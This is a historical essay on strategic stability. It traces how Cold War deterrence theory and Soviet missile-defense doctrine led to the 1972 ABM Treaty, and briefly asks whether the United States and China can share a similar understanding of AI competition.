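# Strategic Stability: How the United States and the Soviet Union Came to Limit Missile Defense, and Whether the United States and China Can Agree on What Makes AI Competition Stable

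## The question, the weapons and the basic terms

Strategic stability exists when rival powers have little reason to strike first or to race for new weapons. The idea grew out of the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. American analysts came to divide it into crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first when war seems near, and arms-race stability, meaning that neither side feels pressure to build more weapons in response to the other's buildup. Several governments now use the phrase more broadly.

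The best-known attempt to write the idea into a treaty concerned missile defenses. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and pressed for limits on weapons built to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American officials argued that defending cities this way made an arms race, and perhaps a war, more likely. Kosygin disagreed and answered that offensive weapons had done far more than defenses to cause tension in the world, according to Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*.

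On 26 May 1972, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, usually called the ABM Treaty. With small exceptions, it barred both countries from defending their territory against long-range missiles. In the preamble, the two governments declared that limiting such defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and lead to "a decrease in the risk of outbreak of war involving nuclear weapons". Kosygin had rejected a similar argument five years earlier.

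Either Soviet leaders had changed their minds about defenses, or they had other reasons to sign. In the Foreign Service Journal's (2020) short version of the first account, the American argument baffled Soviet leaders in 1967, who had probably never heard the relation between offense and defense explained in detail, and by 1972 they accepted it. They were probably not baffled, because Kosygin already knew the argument and disagreed with it. Four months before Glassboro, he had discussed missile defense in London with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. He told them that he "fully understood" the view that one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offensive weapons, according to notes that the State Department (1967) took from the British record. Learning the argument from the Americans therefore does not by itself explain why Soviet leaders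 signed in 1972.

### Missiles, warheads and interceptors

A ballistic missile is a rocket that fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts, mostly above the atmosphere, along a path set by its speed and gravity. Its warhead, which carries the nuclear explosive, separates from the rocket and falls back through the atmosphere onto its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, has a range of more than 5,500 kilometers and took about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Early ICBMs carried one warhead each. Around 1970 the United States began to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target, and the Soviet Union followed. Both these missiles and their warheads are called MIRVs, for "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles". Submarines can also carry long-range ballistic missiles.

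An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor built to destroy incoming missile warheads. It works only as part of a system, which the ABM Treaty defines as currently consisting of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The radars find the incoming objects, work out their paths and guide the interceptors toward them. In the 1960s the interceptors carried nuclear warheads because guidance could not reliably make one object hit another at several kilometers per second. An attacker could confuse the radars with decoys, because above the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

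Nuclear weapons also raised the standard that a defense has to meet. Against ordinary bombing, a defense can miss most of its targets and still win. If it destroys a tenth of a bomber fleet on every raid, only about a third of the fleet remains after ten raids. A nuclear attack can do enough damage the first time that a defense cannot rely on wearing the attacker down. American forces on alert in September 1967 carried more than 2,200 weapons with an average yield of more than a megaton (the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), according to McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). McNamara estimated that 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. On those figures, a Soviet defense would have had to stop more than four in every five weapons just to keep the number that got through below 400, and a few hundred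 would still have been catastrophic.

### Deterrence and the first strike

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by threatening to strike back. A government can rely on it even if it cannot block the enemy's missiles. McNamara's standard for American forces was "assured destruction," the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise attack. He added that this ability must be both actual and credible, because an enemy who doubts that a country would retaliate will not be deterred by its ability to do so.

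The hard part is making sure missiles survive a surprise attack. A missile waiting in its launcher sits in a fixed place the enemy can find. The usual protection is a silo, a reinforced shaft in the ground, but a close enough nuclear explosion will wreck the silo or the missile inside it. How close the explosion must be depends on its size and the strength of the concrete, so better accuracy makes silos less safe even if nobody builds a bigger bomb. The owner could fire before the enemy's warheads land, but would have well under half an hour to decide, based on warning signals that might be false.

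The number of warheads on each missile greatly affects what a country can gain by attacking first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 800 and has none left, while the victim keeps about 200, so the attack is foolish. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo by firing only 667 missiles. Assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently, about 40 of the victim's silos survive, and the attacker still has 333 missiles.

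The 40 surviving missiles carry 120 warheads. A missile defense that would be hopeless against 3,000 warheads might stop most of 120, and a government that had both the accurate missiles and the defense might think it could strike first and survive. Its rival, seeing this, would have reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. These dangers can arise as long as someone believes the defense would work against a weakened attack, even if it would fail against a full one. This is why American officials could regard a shield over cities as a threat.

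McNamara used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just the ability to fire first, which any nuclear power has. He said that the Soviet Union had no such capability and could not get one in the foreseeable future. His inventory of American forces explains his confidence. A Soviet attack would have had to destroy all of them at once: 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers, some 40 percent of them on high alert. The ability to survive such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return is called assured retaliation, or second-strike capability.

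### Three meanings of vulnerability

When both sides have assured retaliation, neither can protect itself from the other. Writers call this physical fact mutual vulnerability, but they also use the term for a government's acknowledgment of the fact and for a decision to preserve it. Much of the disagreement about the subject comes from switching between these three meanings.

George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, complained that neither supporters nor opponents of mutual vulnerability had defined it. *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (Perkovich, 2022) defines two countries as mutually vulnerable if neither can physically prevent the other from inflicting destruction that outweighs whatever they are fighting over. The comparison with what they are fighting over matters because a country that cares enormously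 about a territory may accept risks that its rival would not, so equal exposure to attack need not deter both sides equally.

People also dispute whether mutual vulnerability will last. In an analysis of American policy toward China, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) published the view that mutual vulnerability "is a fact, not a choice", because China could always answer American defenses with more missiles, more warheads on each missile or better countermeasures. Others, whose position is described in The National Interest's *How to Stop the Scary Slide in U.S.-China Ties*, reply that it is a policy choice, because the United States could build a national defense good enough to end its vulnerability. The two sides disagree about whether cost and engineering will allow a rich and determined defender to outbuild a rich and determined attacker. In 1967, the American and Soviet numbers gave little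 reason to think the defender could.

Acknowledging vulnerability is a political act, and a government can know that it is vulnerable and plan on that basis while refusing to say so. In the Pacific Forum's *Should the United States acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China?*, David Santoro found that states are reluctant to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, "let alone accept" it, and that those that do acknowledge it often keep trying to escape it. One reason for silence is fear of how others would interpret an acknowledgment. Perkovich quotes the American analyst Matthew Costlow, who argues that Beijing would take such a statement from Washington as a sign that the United States intended to sacrifice any interest that conflicted with China's, and that the statement would frighten American allies.

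A government preserves vulnerability by choosing not to build defenses it could build, or by agreeing to limit them, so that the other side stays confident in its own ability to retaliate. The ABM Treaty committed both governments to this. One can accept that vulnerability exists and still oppose a commitment to preserve it, as the American strategist Donald Brennan did. In 1969 he put "mutual" in front of McNamara's "assured destruction" to produce the acronym MAD. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts, Brennan allowed that technology and politics might make the condition inevitable for a time, but he objected to any eagerness to perpetuate it.

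Costlow objects to what a declaration of vulnerability would signal, and that objection would hold even if no defense could ever work. Brennan objects to giving up the search for a way to escape vulnerability, whether or not anyone declares it. Perkovich recommends that Washington both acknowledge vulnerability and base policy on it, so he has to answer both objections. An account of the Cold War in War on the Rocks also lists "acknowledgment, acceptance, and maintenance" of shared vulnerability separately, and credits all three with contributing to stability between the superpowers.

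The distinction changes what it means to say that two rivals "agree". Kosygin told the British in February 1967 that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy than defensive ones. He and McNamara largely agreed on that point but disagreed about what a government should do about it. A historian who asked only whether both men understood the danger would wrongly conclude that they agreed on policy. It is also possible to overlook a real agreement, since two governments may keep to limits that preserve their vulnerability for decades even if one of them never comes to think that vulnerability is good.

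### Doctrine and interest

In this report, a doctrine is a set of beliefs about how wars start and how weapons affect them, which a government uses to make its plans. An interest is what the government gains from a particular deal. Both can favor the same choice, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell them apart.

Kosygin expressed both a doctrine and an interest in his London conversation. He said that if all countries could perfect their missile defenses, mankind could live in peace, because nuclear war would have been neutralized. This doctrine directly contradicted the American one. Later in the same talk, according to the State Department notes, he said that he did not want to develop ABM systems because "they were very costly". That interest in saving money would favor a deal with the Americans on the right terms. A Soviet leader could have signed the 1972 treaty to save money without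 ever renouncing the doctrine.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, thought it almost trivial to say that arms control is possible because the superpowers had common as well as conflicting interests. If common interests are enough, a signed treaty is weak evidence of common beliefs. Better evidence would come from what officials said to each other in private, what their armed forces planned and bought, and above all what they did when circumstances changed. A government that gave up defenses because they were expensive, or because its rival was ahead in building them, may later lose that reason, while one that thought them dangerous would still have its reason even if they became cheap.

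Any account of Soviet beliefs also needs to specify whose beliefs it describes. According to the Foreign Service Journal, nuclear doctrine in the Soviet Union belonged strictly to the military leadership. Diplomats, party leaders and generals could have supported the same treaty with quite different ideas of its purpose.

### Main events, 1957–1972

- August 1957: The Soviet Union tested the first ICBM. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
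- November 1960: The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol.
- October 1962: The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.
- October 1964: China exploded its first nuclear device.
- December 1966: McNamara wrote, in a draft memorandum for Johnson, the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), that the Soviet Union had started to deploy an ABM system around Moscow.
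- January 1967: Johnson used the State of the Union address to urge Moscow to join in a halt to missile defenses.
- 2 March 1967: Johnson disclosed that Kosygin had agreed to talks on the subject, as Anderson (1967), in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, reported from Moscow.
- 23 and 25 June 1967: Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro.
- September 1967: The United States announced a "thin" ABM system, ostensibly against China, a decision that alarmed its European allies, according to Dawn.
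- 1 July 1968: Johnson announced that arms talks with Moscow would start soon, as Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, told American listeners that day.
- August 1968: The Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and plans for a summit on arms control collapsed.
- November 1969: The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT.
- 26 May 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow, together with an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers.
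- 3 October 1972: The treaty entered into force, as noted in Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

People now ask the same question about the United States and China because the two governments are competing for the lead in AI while negotiating over its dangers. In September 2026 they agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that their presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such agreements could rest on a shared idea of what makes the competition dangerous, or on interests that happen to coincide for now.

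## American ideas of stable deterrence, 1954–1964

The argument that American officials put to Kosygin in 1967 was less than ten years old. It grew out of a practical question in the early 1950s about where the US Air Force should keep its bombers.

### From bomber bases to the second strike

In the summer of 1951 RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, began to study how well American bombers could fight after an atomic attack on their bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from their own supplies and from the points where Soviet air attacks on them could start. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the bombers' flight but made them easier to destroy on the ground. During the 1950s the Air Force brought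 many bombers home and used its overseas bases mainly for refueling.

Missiles made bombers harder to protect. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned for the bombers would be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with almost no warning. In 1956 Wohlstetter recommended getting bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. Because the alarm might be false, the bombers would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to go on. The Air Force adopted this "fail-safe" procedure, according to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of the idea of nuclear stability.

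By then many commentators believed that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible, because each side could destroy the other. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that a country deters an attack only with the weapons that would survive it. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, attacking would still be madness. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were in strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

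Wohlstetter argued that a retaliating force must do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A weapon that does one of these easily may fail at another. Polaris submarines would be hard to find, for example, but an attacker might jam their communications or destroy the centers that send their orders.

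Wohlstetter compared two countries that could each wipe out the other's forces to gunfighters in a Western. Each can hope to survive only by shooting first, so even a country that wants peace has a reason to attack. If both can retaliate after being hit, that reason disappears, and both can wait when a warning is doubtful. He also criticized the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was sending to Europe. They were too exposed to survive an attack but close enough to the Soviet Union to deliver one, so they could provoke a war instead of deterring it.

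Some readers did not take Wohlstetter's essay as a case for protecting weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the editors concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". But Wohlstetter's own figures are evidence against relying on the number of weapons. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy it if it had no other protection. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

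### The fear of being attacked first

Wohlstetter mainly feared a deliberate Soviet attack. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how two countries could end up in a war that neither wanted. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

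In a simple version of the calculation, let S be the loss a country expects if it strikes first, and R the loss it expects if it waits and the other side strikes. If the chance of an attack is p, and the country loses nothing when no attack comes, its expected loss from waiting is p × R. Striking first has the smaller expected loss when p × R is greater than S, which means when p is greater than S/R.

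If R is 100 and S is 90, a country should wait unless it puts the chance of attack above 90 percent. If S is 40 instead, it should strike when it puts that chance above 40 percent. Peace is the best outcome in both cases, but it takes much less fear to start a war in the second. Leaders who think an attack is as likely as not would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

This is the problem of crisis stability. S depends largely on how many weapons the enemy would have left after a first strike. If those weapons are exposed, S is low and striking first is tempting. Protecting them well brings S close to R, so that striking first is justified only for a side that is nearly certain it will be attacked.

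The calculation measures all losses on one scale, gives no value to victory and uses the same S whether or not the enemy was really about to attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used a more general rule, which compares the odds of an enemy attack with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. With S at 40 and R at 100, attacking by mistake means a loss of 40, and waiting by mistake means an extra loss of 60. Odds of 40 to 60 are a probability of 40 percent, so the two rules give the same result.

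Schelling then tested whether each side's fear of attack could keep increasing the other's. In one version of his model, each side had a known chance of attacking irrationally, and a successful surprise attack was worth half as much as peace. When the chance of an irrational attack was 20 percent on both sides, both held back. When it was 80 percent on one side, the other attacked in self-defense, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacked as well. The players either kept the peace or went to war at once, with no gradual rise in the chance of war.

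Schelling's model produced a gradual spiral of fear only when he added warning systems. A radar crew that reacts to fainter signals will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. Suppose one country becomes more afraid and makes its warning system more sensitive. It is now more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other country a reason to make its own system more sensitive. If each side answers a one-point rise in the other's chance of attacking with a half-point rise of its own, the rises shrink with every round and die out. If each answers with 1.2 points, they grow. Schelling called the balance stable if the two response rates multiplied together came to less than one, as in the first case.

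The two countries would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. An agreement to do this is hard to enforce because neither can see how long the other will wait to be sure an alarm is real. Schelling suggested that each side could instead visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even help improve the other's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

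In April 1958, while Schelling was writing, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly described much the same danger. He said that American and Soviet bombers, both sent up by false radar signals, might meet over the Arctic and mistake each other for a real attack. He was also trying to embarrass the Americans over their bomber flights, so the speech is weak evidence of Soviet doctrine. But it does show that, nine years before Glassboro, the idea that mutual alarm could start a war was known in Moscow.

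Wilson shows that Schelling wrote about stability before Wohlstetter did, although historians often present Schelling's idea as an extension of Wohlstetter's. Schelling wrote his paper in London in early 1958, apparently without knowing RAND's work on protecting bombers, and Wohlstetter began to write about "stability" only after the paper had circulated at RAND. In a draft that September, Wohlstetter wrote that the balance was "unstable", crossed the word out, and added that it would take great ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". Wilson also argues that Schelling took his mathematics from the economic models of his youth, in which a shock to national income either dies out or grows. The equations are very similar, although Schelling never recognized the connection.

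### The Geneva conference of 1958

In July 1958 the Soviet government accepted President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal for a conference of experts on surprise attack. The American Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared for "discussions (not negotiations)", and RAND supplied papers and some of the delegation. One preparatory paper, *Stability* (1958), dated 29 October, set out criteria for judging how well different American and Soviet forces, including missile-only forces, would stand up to the danger of surprise attack. Within about six months of RAND printing Schelling's article, American officials had made the new idea a standard for judging inspection plans.

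The conference met in Geneva that autumn and ended without agreement. The Soviet side proposed inspection in a zone reaching 800 kilometers on either side of the line dividing Europe. William Foster, who led the American delegation, considered this obviously inadequate, according to a U.S. State Department record. He denied that the talks had been futile, citing intelligence on Soviet military thinking, unity among the five Western delegations and a better American understanding of inspection. These were gains for the West, and he listed no idea that the two sides had come to share.

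Inspection was also a weaker remedy than it had seemed in 1955, when Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side could photograph the other's territory from the air. Wohlstetter pointed out that no photograph could show what the crew of a missile base intended to do. Schelling added that inspectors might make an attack more tempting. High winds had once disabled a very large part of the American bomber force, and an enemy with inspectors at the bases would have known exactly when it was safe to attack.

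Schelling joined RAND for a year in late summer 1958 and took up Wohlstetter's distinction between striking first and striking second. By December he was calling the balance stable when neither side, by striking first, could destroy the other's ability to strike back. This definition combined Wohlstetter's concern with whether weapons would survive an attack and Schelling's concern with mutual fear. Later writers usually treat the two as one idea.

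The new definition changed which defenses counted as useful. Schelling doubted that a defense with an even chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb was worth much, but he thought one that saved a good part of the American bomber force might guarantee retaliation and so prevent the attack. He also reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving.

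These ideas also changed the purpose of arms control. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemies. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, turned this argument into a general program based on the interest that even enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants. Arms control could therefore mean different weapons or better communications as well as fewer weapons. Members of the new Kennedy administration received copies of the book within weeks of taking office, as Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*.

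### How a missile defense could make war more likely

A defense too weak to stop a full attack can still undermine deterrence. Suppose, for example, that countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If either strikes first, it aims one warhead at each of the other's missiles, and each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, so the victim keeps 300 missiles. If 200 warheads arriving in retaliation are enough to deter an attack, both countries are deterred when neither has defenses, because all 300 would arrive.

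Now A builds an ABM system that can stop 150 warheads.

| Warheads arriving on A | Without A's defense | With A's defense |
|---|---:|---:|
| B strikes first with 1,000 missiles | 1,000 | 850 |
| B retaliates with its 300 surviving missiles | 300 | 150 |
| Retaliation needed to deter A | 200 | 200 |

The defense does little for A if B attacks first, because 850 warheads still get through. It does much more if A attacks first, because it cuts B's retaliation in half, to below the level that deters. The defense therefore weakens crisis stability by giving A more reason to strike first. If losses were proportional to the warheads that arrive, A would lose less by striking first whenever it thought the chance of a B attack was above about 18 percent (150/850), down from 30 percent (300/1,000) without the defense. B's own threshold would not change, but B would have more reason to expect an attack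 and so to strike before it came. These percentages are rough, since the first few hundred warheads on cities would do most of the damage.

B can restore its deterrent by building more missiles. A's defense can stop 150, so 350 must survive an attack by A for 200 to get through. If 30 percent survive, B needs about 1,167 missiles. This matters for arms-race stability because A's defense gives B a reason to build more.

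The figure of 1,167 depends on A adding warheads too, so that it can still aim one at every missile. If A stayed at 1,000 warheads, B would need only 50 more missiles, because A would have no warheads to aim at them. If A then built 50 more warheads, B would expect to lose 35 of its new missiles and would have to replace them. A would then add warheads to target the replacements, and each round of additions would be smaller than the last until B reached about 1,167 missiles. If A also improved its defense, B would need more than three extra missiles for every extra warhead A could stop.

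The example also assumes that the defense stops the same number of warheads in a large attack as in a small one, and that it still works when B strikes first. It assumes that B does not fire its missiles before A's warheads land, and that neither country has bombers or submarines. In this example, where B puts its missiles matters more than how many it has. If B put just 50 more missiles on submarines that A could not find, 200 warheads would again arrive, and A could not cancel them by building more warheads.

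### When the two kinds of stability conflict

Crisis stability and arms-race stability can conflict. In the example, B makes a crisis safer by building 167 missiles, but arms-race stability is supposed to prevent such buildups.

Schelling found a similar conflict in the size of missile forces. Suppose a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs a little more than 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800. If it has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. A treaty that cut both sides from 800 missiles to 200 would therefore leave each with almost enough for a successful first strike. A side that secretly kept a few extra missiles would gain much more at the lower level. Schelling thought the example too simple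 to justify an arms race, but he used it to show that disarmament does not automatically make war less likely.

Submarines raised the same difficulty. The US Navy was working hard on better ways to detect Soviet submarines, and Schelling thought it had to, if only to learn how to hide its own. But he also thought Americans should perhaps hope the problem had no solution, because if neither side could find the other's submarines, neither could expect to escape retaliation.

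### Objections made at the time

Critics objected that nobody makes such a decision by multiplying probabilities and losses. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz called Schelling and his colleagues "new civilian militarists" who treated nuclear war as an intellectual game. Anatol Rapoport, himself an expert on game theory, attacked this way of thinking in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Schelling reviewed the book and rejected its argument, though he had admitted in 1960 that a theory of rational behavior might be a caricature. The objection is strong against the thresholds, since no leader could know S, R or p, but weaker against the advice to protect retaliatory forces, because a frightened or confused leader also benefits from having time to wait.

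Another objection was that wars have political causes. Schelling and Halperin assumed that the likelihood of war depended mainly on military technology and on what each side expected of the other. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, noted that writers who reasoned this way often took for granted that both sides wanted stability, and made vulnerable first-strike weapons "the villains of the piece". The former diplomat George Kennan thought the American concern with surprise attack was obsessive. Wohlstetter did allow for political causes, and thought Soviet leaders might strike first if they were losing a war elsewhere or feared that revolts in Eastern Europe would spread to Russia.

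The crisis over West Berlin showed why the objection mattered. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the United States could not defend it with non-nuclear forces. In July 1961 Schelling advised President John Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should use them to make Soviet leaders fear a general war. Gavin argues that this contradicted Schelling's work on stability, because the United States was trying to remove the risk of an unwanted war while using that same risk to protect its allies. He credits a political settlement in 1963, not stable weapons, with easing the conflict in Europe. His account is good evidence that protected weapons were not enough to keep the peace, though it does not show that vulnerable weapons were safe.

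Schelling called a weapon that could kill people but could not damage the other side's forces "profoundly defensive", because its owner gained nothing by using it first. He compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages, in which each country holds the other's population. On this view, a government that protects its own people deprives its rival of hostages, and the rival may feel threatened. Critics found it perverse to treat the protection of civilians as a provocation, and this was the objection that mattered most for missile defense.

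Wohlstetter did not go that far. He wanted to defend cities in case war began by accident, although he saw no reliable way to save them from a well-planned surprise attack. He wrote that such defenses might mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million. So around 1960, the leading American writers on stable deterrence had not agreed that defending cities was dangerous. Later in the decade, McNamara argued to the Soviet government that it was, and Kosygin answered with much the same objection about protecting people.

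## Soviet doctrine and the case for missile defense, 1960–1966

On 22 June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union by surprise and destroyed much of its air force on the ground. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war. Twenty years later, veterans of the war ran the Soviet armed forces, and they had strong reasons to distrust any theory that required leaving their cities open to attack.

The Soviet Union also had a separate service for defense, the national air defense forces (PVO), which ran the country's radars, fighter-interceptors and antiaircraft missiles under its own commander in chief. The service began to grow quickly after the Korean War, while the United States was enlarging its bomber fleet. The RAND analyst Thomas Wolfe observed in *Soviet Strategy at the Crossroads* (1964) that, until long-range missiles arrived, Soviet leaders usually favored strategic defense over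 strategic offense when the two competed for money. By 1964 Soviet officers were writing that air defense now had to deal mainly with missiles.

The United States was also far ahead in nuclear weapons. At the time of the Cuban crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs. The United States had several times as many, as well as Polaris submarines and more than a thousand bombers. In a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that June, McNamara had said that military targets should take priority over cities in a nuclear war. Americans could describe this as a way to save lives, but it could also be a plan to destroy Soviet missiles before launch, and Soviet commentators attacked it repeatedly.

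Soviet officers also expected to have to fight if deterrence failed. Wolfe describes a long argument among them about whether to build forces mainly to deter an enemy or to fight a war. They disagreed as well about whether a nuclear war would end within days or continue long after the first exchange. For those who expected a long war, a defense that saved some factories, railways and headquarters was useful even if most of the country was destroyed.

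### Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy*

The best-known statement of this doctrine is *Military Strategy*, which a team of officers wrote under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky's direction. It appeared in 1962, with revised editions in 1963 and around 1967. The publisher printed 30,000 copies of the third edition as part of a series for officers to study on their own.

The second edition was more hopeful about missile defense than the first. The 1962 edition said that the problem had a technical solution in principle, but that ballistic missiles used in large numbers were still practically invulnerable. The 1963 edition dropped that warning. It said that the skillful use of modern defenses permitted "the complete destruction of all attacking enemy planes and missiles," and it called the defense of the rear against nuclear blows a key problem of Soviet strategy.

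Both editions, however, judged the means of nuclear attack superior to the means of defense. The book also said that the country's protection would come mainly from destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons at their bases. As Wolfe pointed out, Soviet forces could do this only by attacking before those weapons left. The book denied any such intention. The foreword to the second edition quoted the defense minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, who rejected the saying that attack is the best form of defense and proposed to warn the enemy of Soviet strength instead. But Malinovsky also spoke of breaking up an enemy's plans with a crushing blow "in good time."

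So interceptors had a supporting role. Soviet missiles would destroy what they could on the ground, and the PVO would try to stop the rest. American theorists of stability worried about this combination of a first strike and a defense. Wolfe did not think Soviet leaders planned to start a war, since the balance of forces made it hard to see how they could gain by it. Soviet writers who argued that their missiles would survive an American attack never mentioned missile defense as a reason, and Wolfe inferred that they saw it as protection for cities or did not yet take it seriously.

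### From System A to the Moscow system

According to an East View Press account, Soviet missile defense originated in the German V-2 attacks on London in 1944, which neither fighters nor antiaircraft guns could stop. In 1953 seven senior commanders, including Sokolovsky, warned the party leadership that the country's air defenses could not stop ballistic missiles.

The engineer Grigory Kisunko then led an experimental program, System A, at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan. Three radars at separate sites measured the distance to an incoming warhead, and a computer calculated its position from the three distances. On 4 March 1961 the system guided an interceptor close to the dummy warhead of a medium-range missile. The interceptor exploded a non-nuclear charge that threw thousands of pellets into the dummy warhead's path and destroyed the warhead. This was a remarkable feat, but the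 crew faced a single target and knew roughly when and from where it would come.

Kisunko's system for Moscow, the A-35, had to stop faster warheads from intercontinental missiles. Its interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, carried a nuclear warhead. According to a 1965 Soviet handbook, interceptors had to meet their targets where there was almost no air, and ordinary explosives could do little damage there. A nuclear explosion could disable a warhead with radiation and heat.

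The work went slowly. Harlan Cleveland (1967), the American ambassador to NATO, told its governing council that the irregular pace suggested a false start, technical trouble and a return to research. He added that a second Soviet system, at sites across the country, was probably meant to shoot down aircraft.

The Soviet Union eventually installed 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow. In 1967 McNamara listed 1,656 American long-range missiles on land and at sea, so 64 perfect interceptors could have stopped about 4 percent of them if each missile carried one warhead. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each incoming object to be safe, they could have attacked 32 objects, fewer than the 40 that four missiles would have produced if each released one warhead and nine convincing decoys. The system might have stopped a few simple missiles fired by accident or by a weak power, but it could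 not have saved Moscow from a deliberate American attack.

### Boasts and contradictions

Soviet leaders publicly claimed far more than their engineers had achieved. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967) lists 126 public statements by date. In January 1960 Malinovsky wrote that a ballistic missile would inevitably reach its target. In September 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American journalist that he was very satisfied with the scientists working on missile defense. A month later Malinovsky told a party congress that the scientists had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight, and other commanders repeated this almost word for word for the next two years. In July 1962 Khrushchev boasted of antimissile missiles that could hit "a fly in space," but in private he admitted that enough missiles would get through to cause serious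 damage.

The claims also contradicted each other. On 7 November 1963, the Soviet Union paraded a new interceptor, which NATO called Griffon, through Red Square, and Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the chief of the General Staff, said that the armed forces could now intercept any enemy missile. Ten days later, Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wrote that no existing defense could ward off a nuclear missile attack, because the missiles were so fast and radars could hardly tell a warhead from a dummy. Krylov was praising his own missiles, but his reasons applied equally to Soviet defenses against American missiles.

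American analysts suspected that the Griffon was only an improved antiaircraft missile. In January 1967 an American attaché raised this with a Soviet general, Chernyshev, who answered that sometimes "it pays to be cunning." Soviet boasts had become more modest by then. In April 1966 Malinovsky claimed only that Soviet defenses could destroy any aircraft and "many" missiles.

### Talensky's argument

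Major General Nikolai Talensky, who wrote on military affairs for a wide public and often met Western scientists, made the most careful Soviet case for missile defense in a Moscow journal in October 1964. A few years earlier, according to Time's *Russia*, he had written in the same journal that there was no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack. He now argued that missiles would follow the course of earlier weapons. He argued that a new weapon is often most effective when it first appears, because its victims have not yet developed defenses, but that defenses then catch up and a sound military force combines them with offensive weapons.

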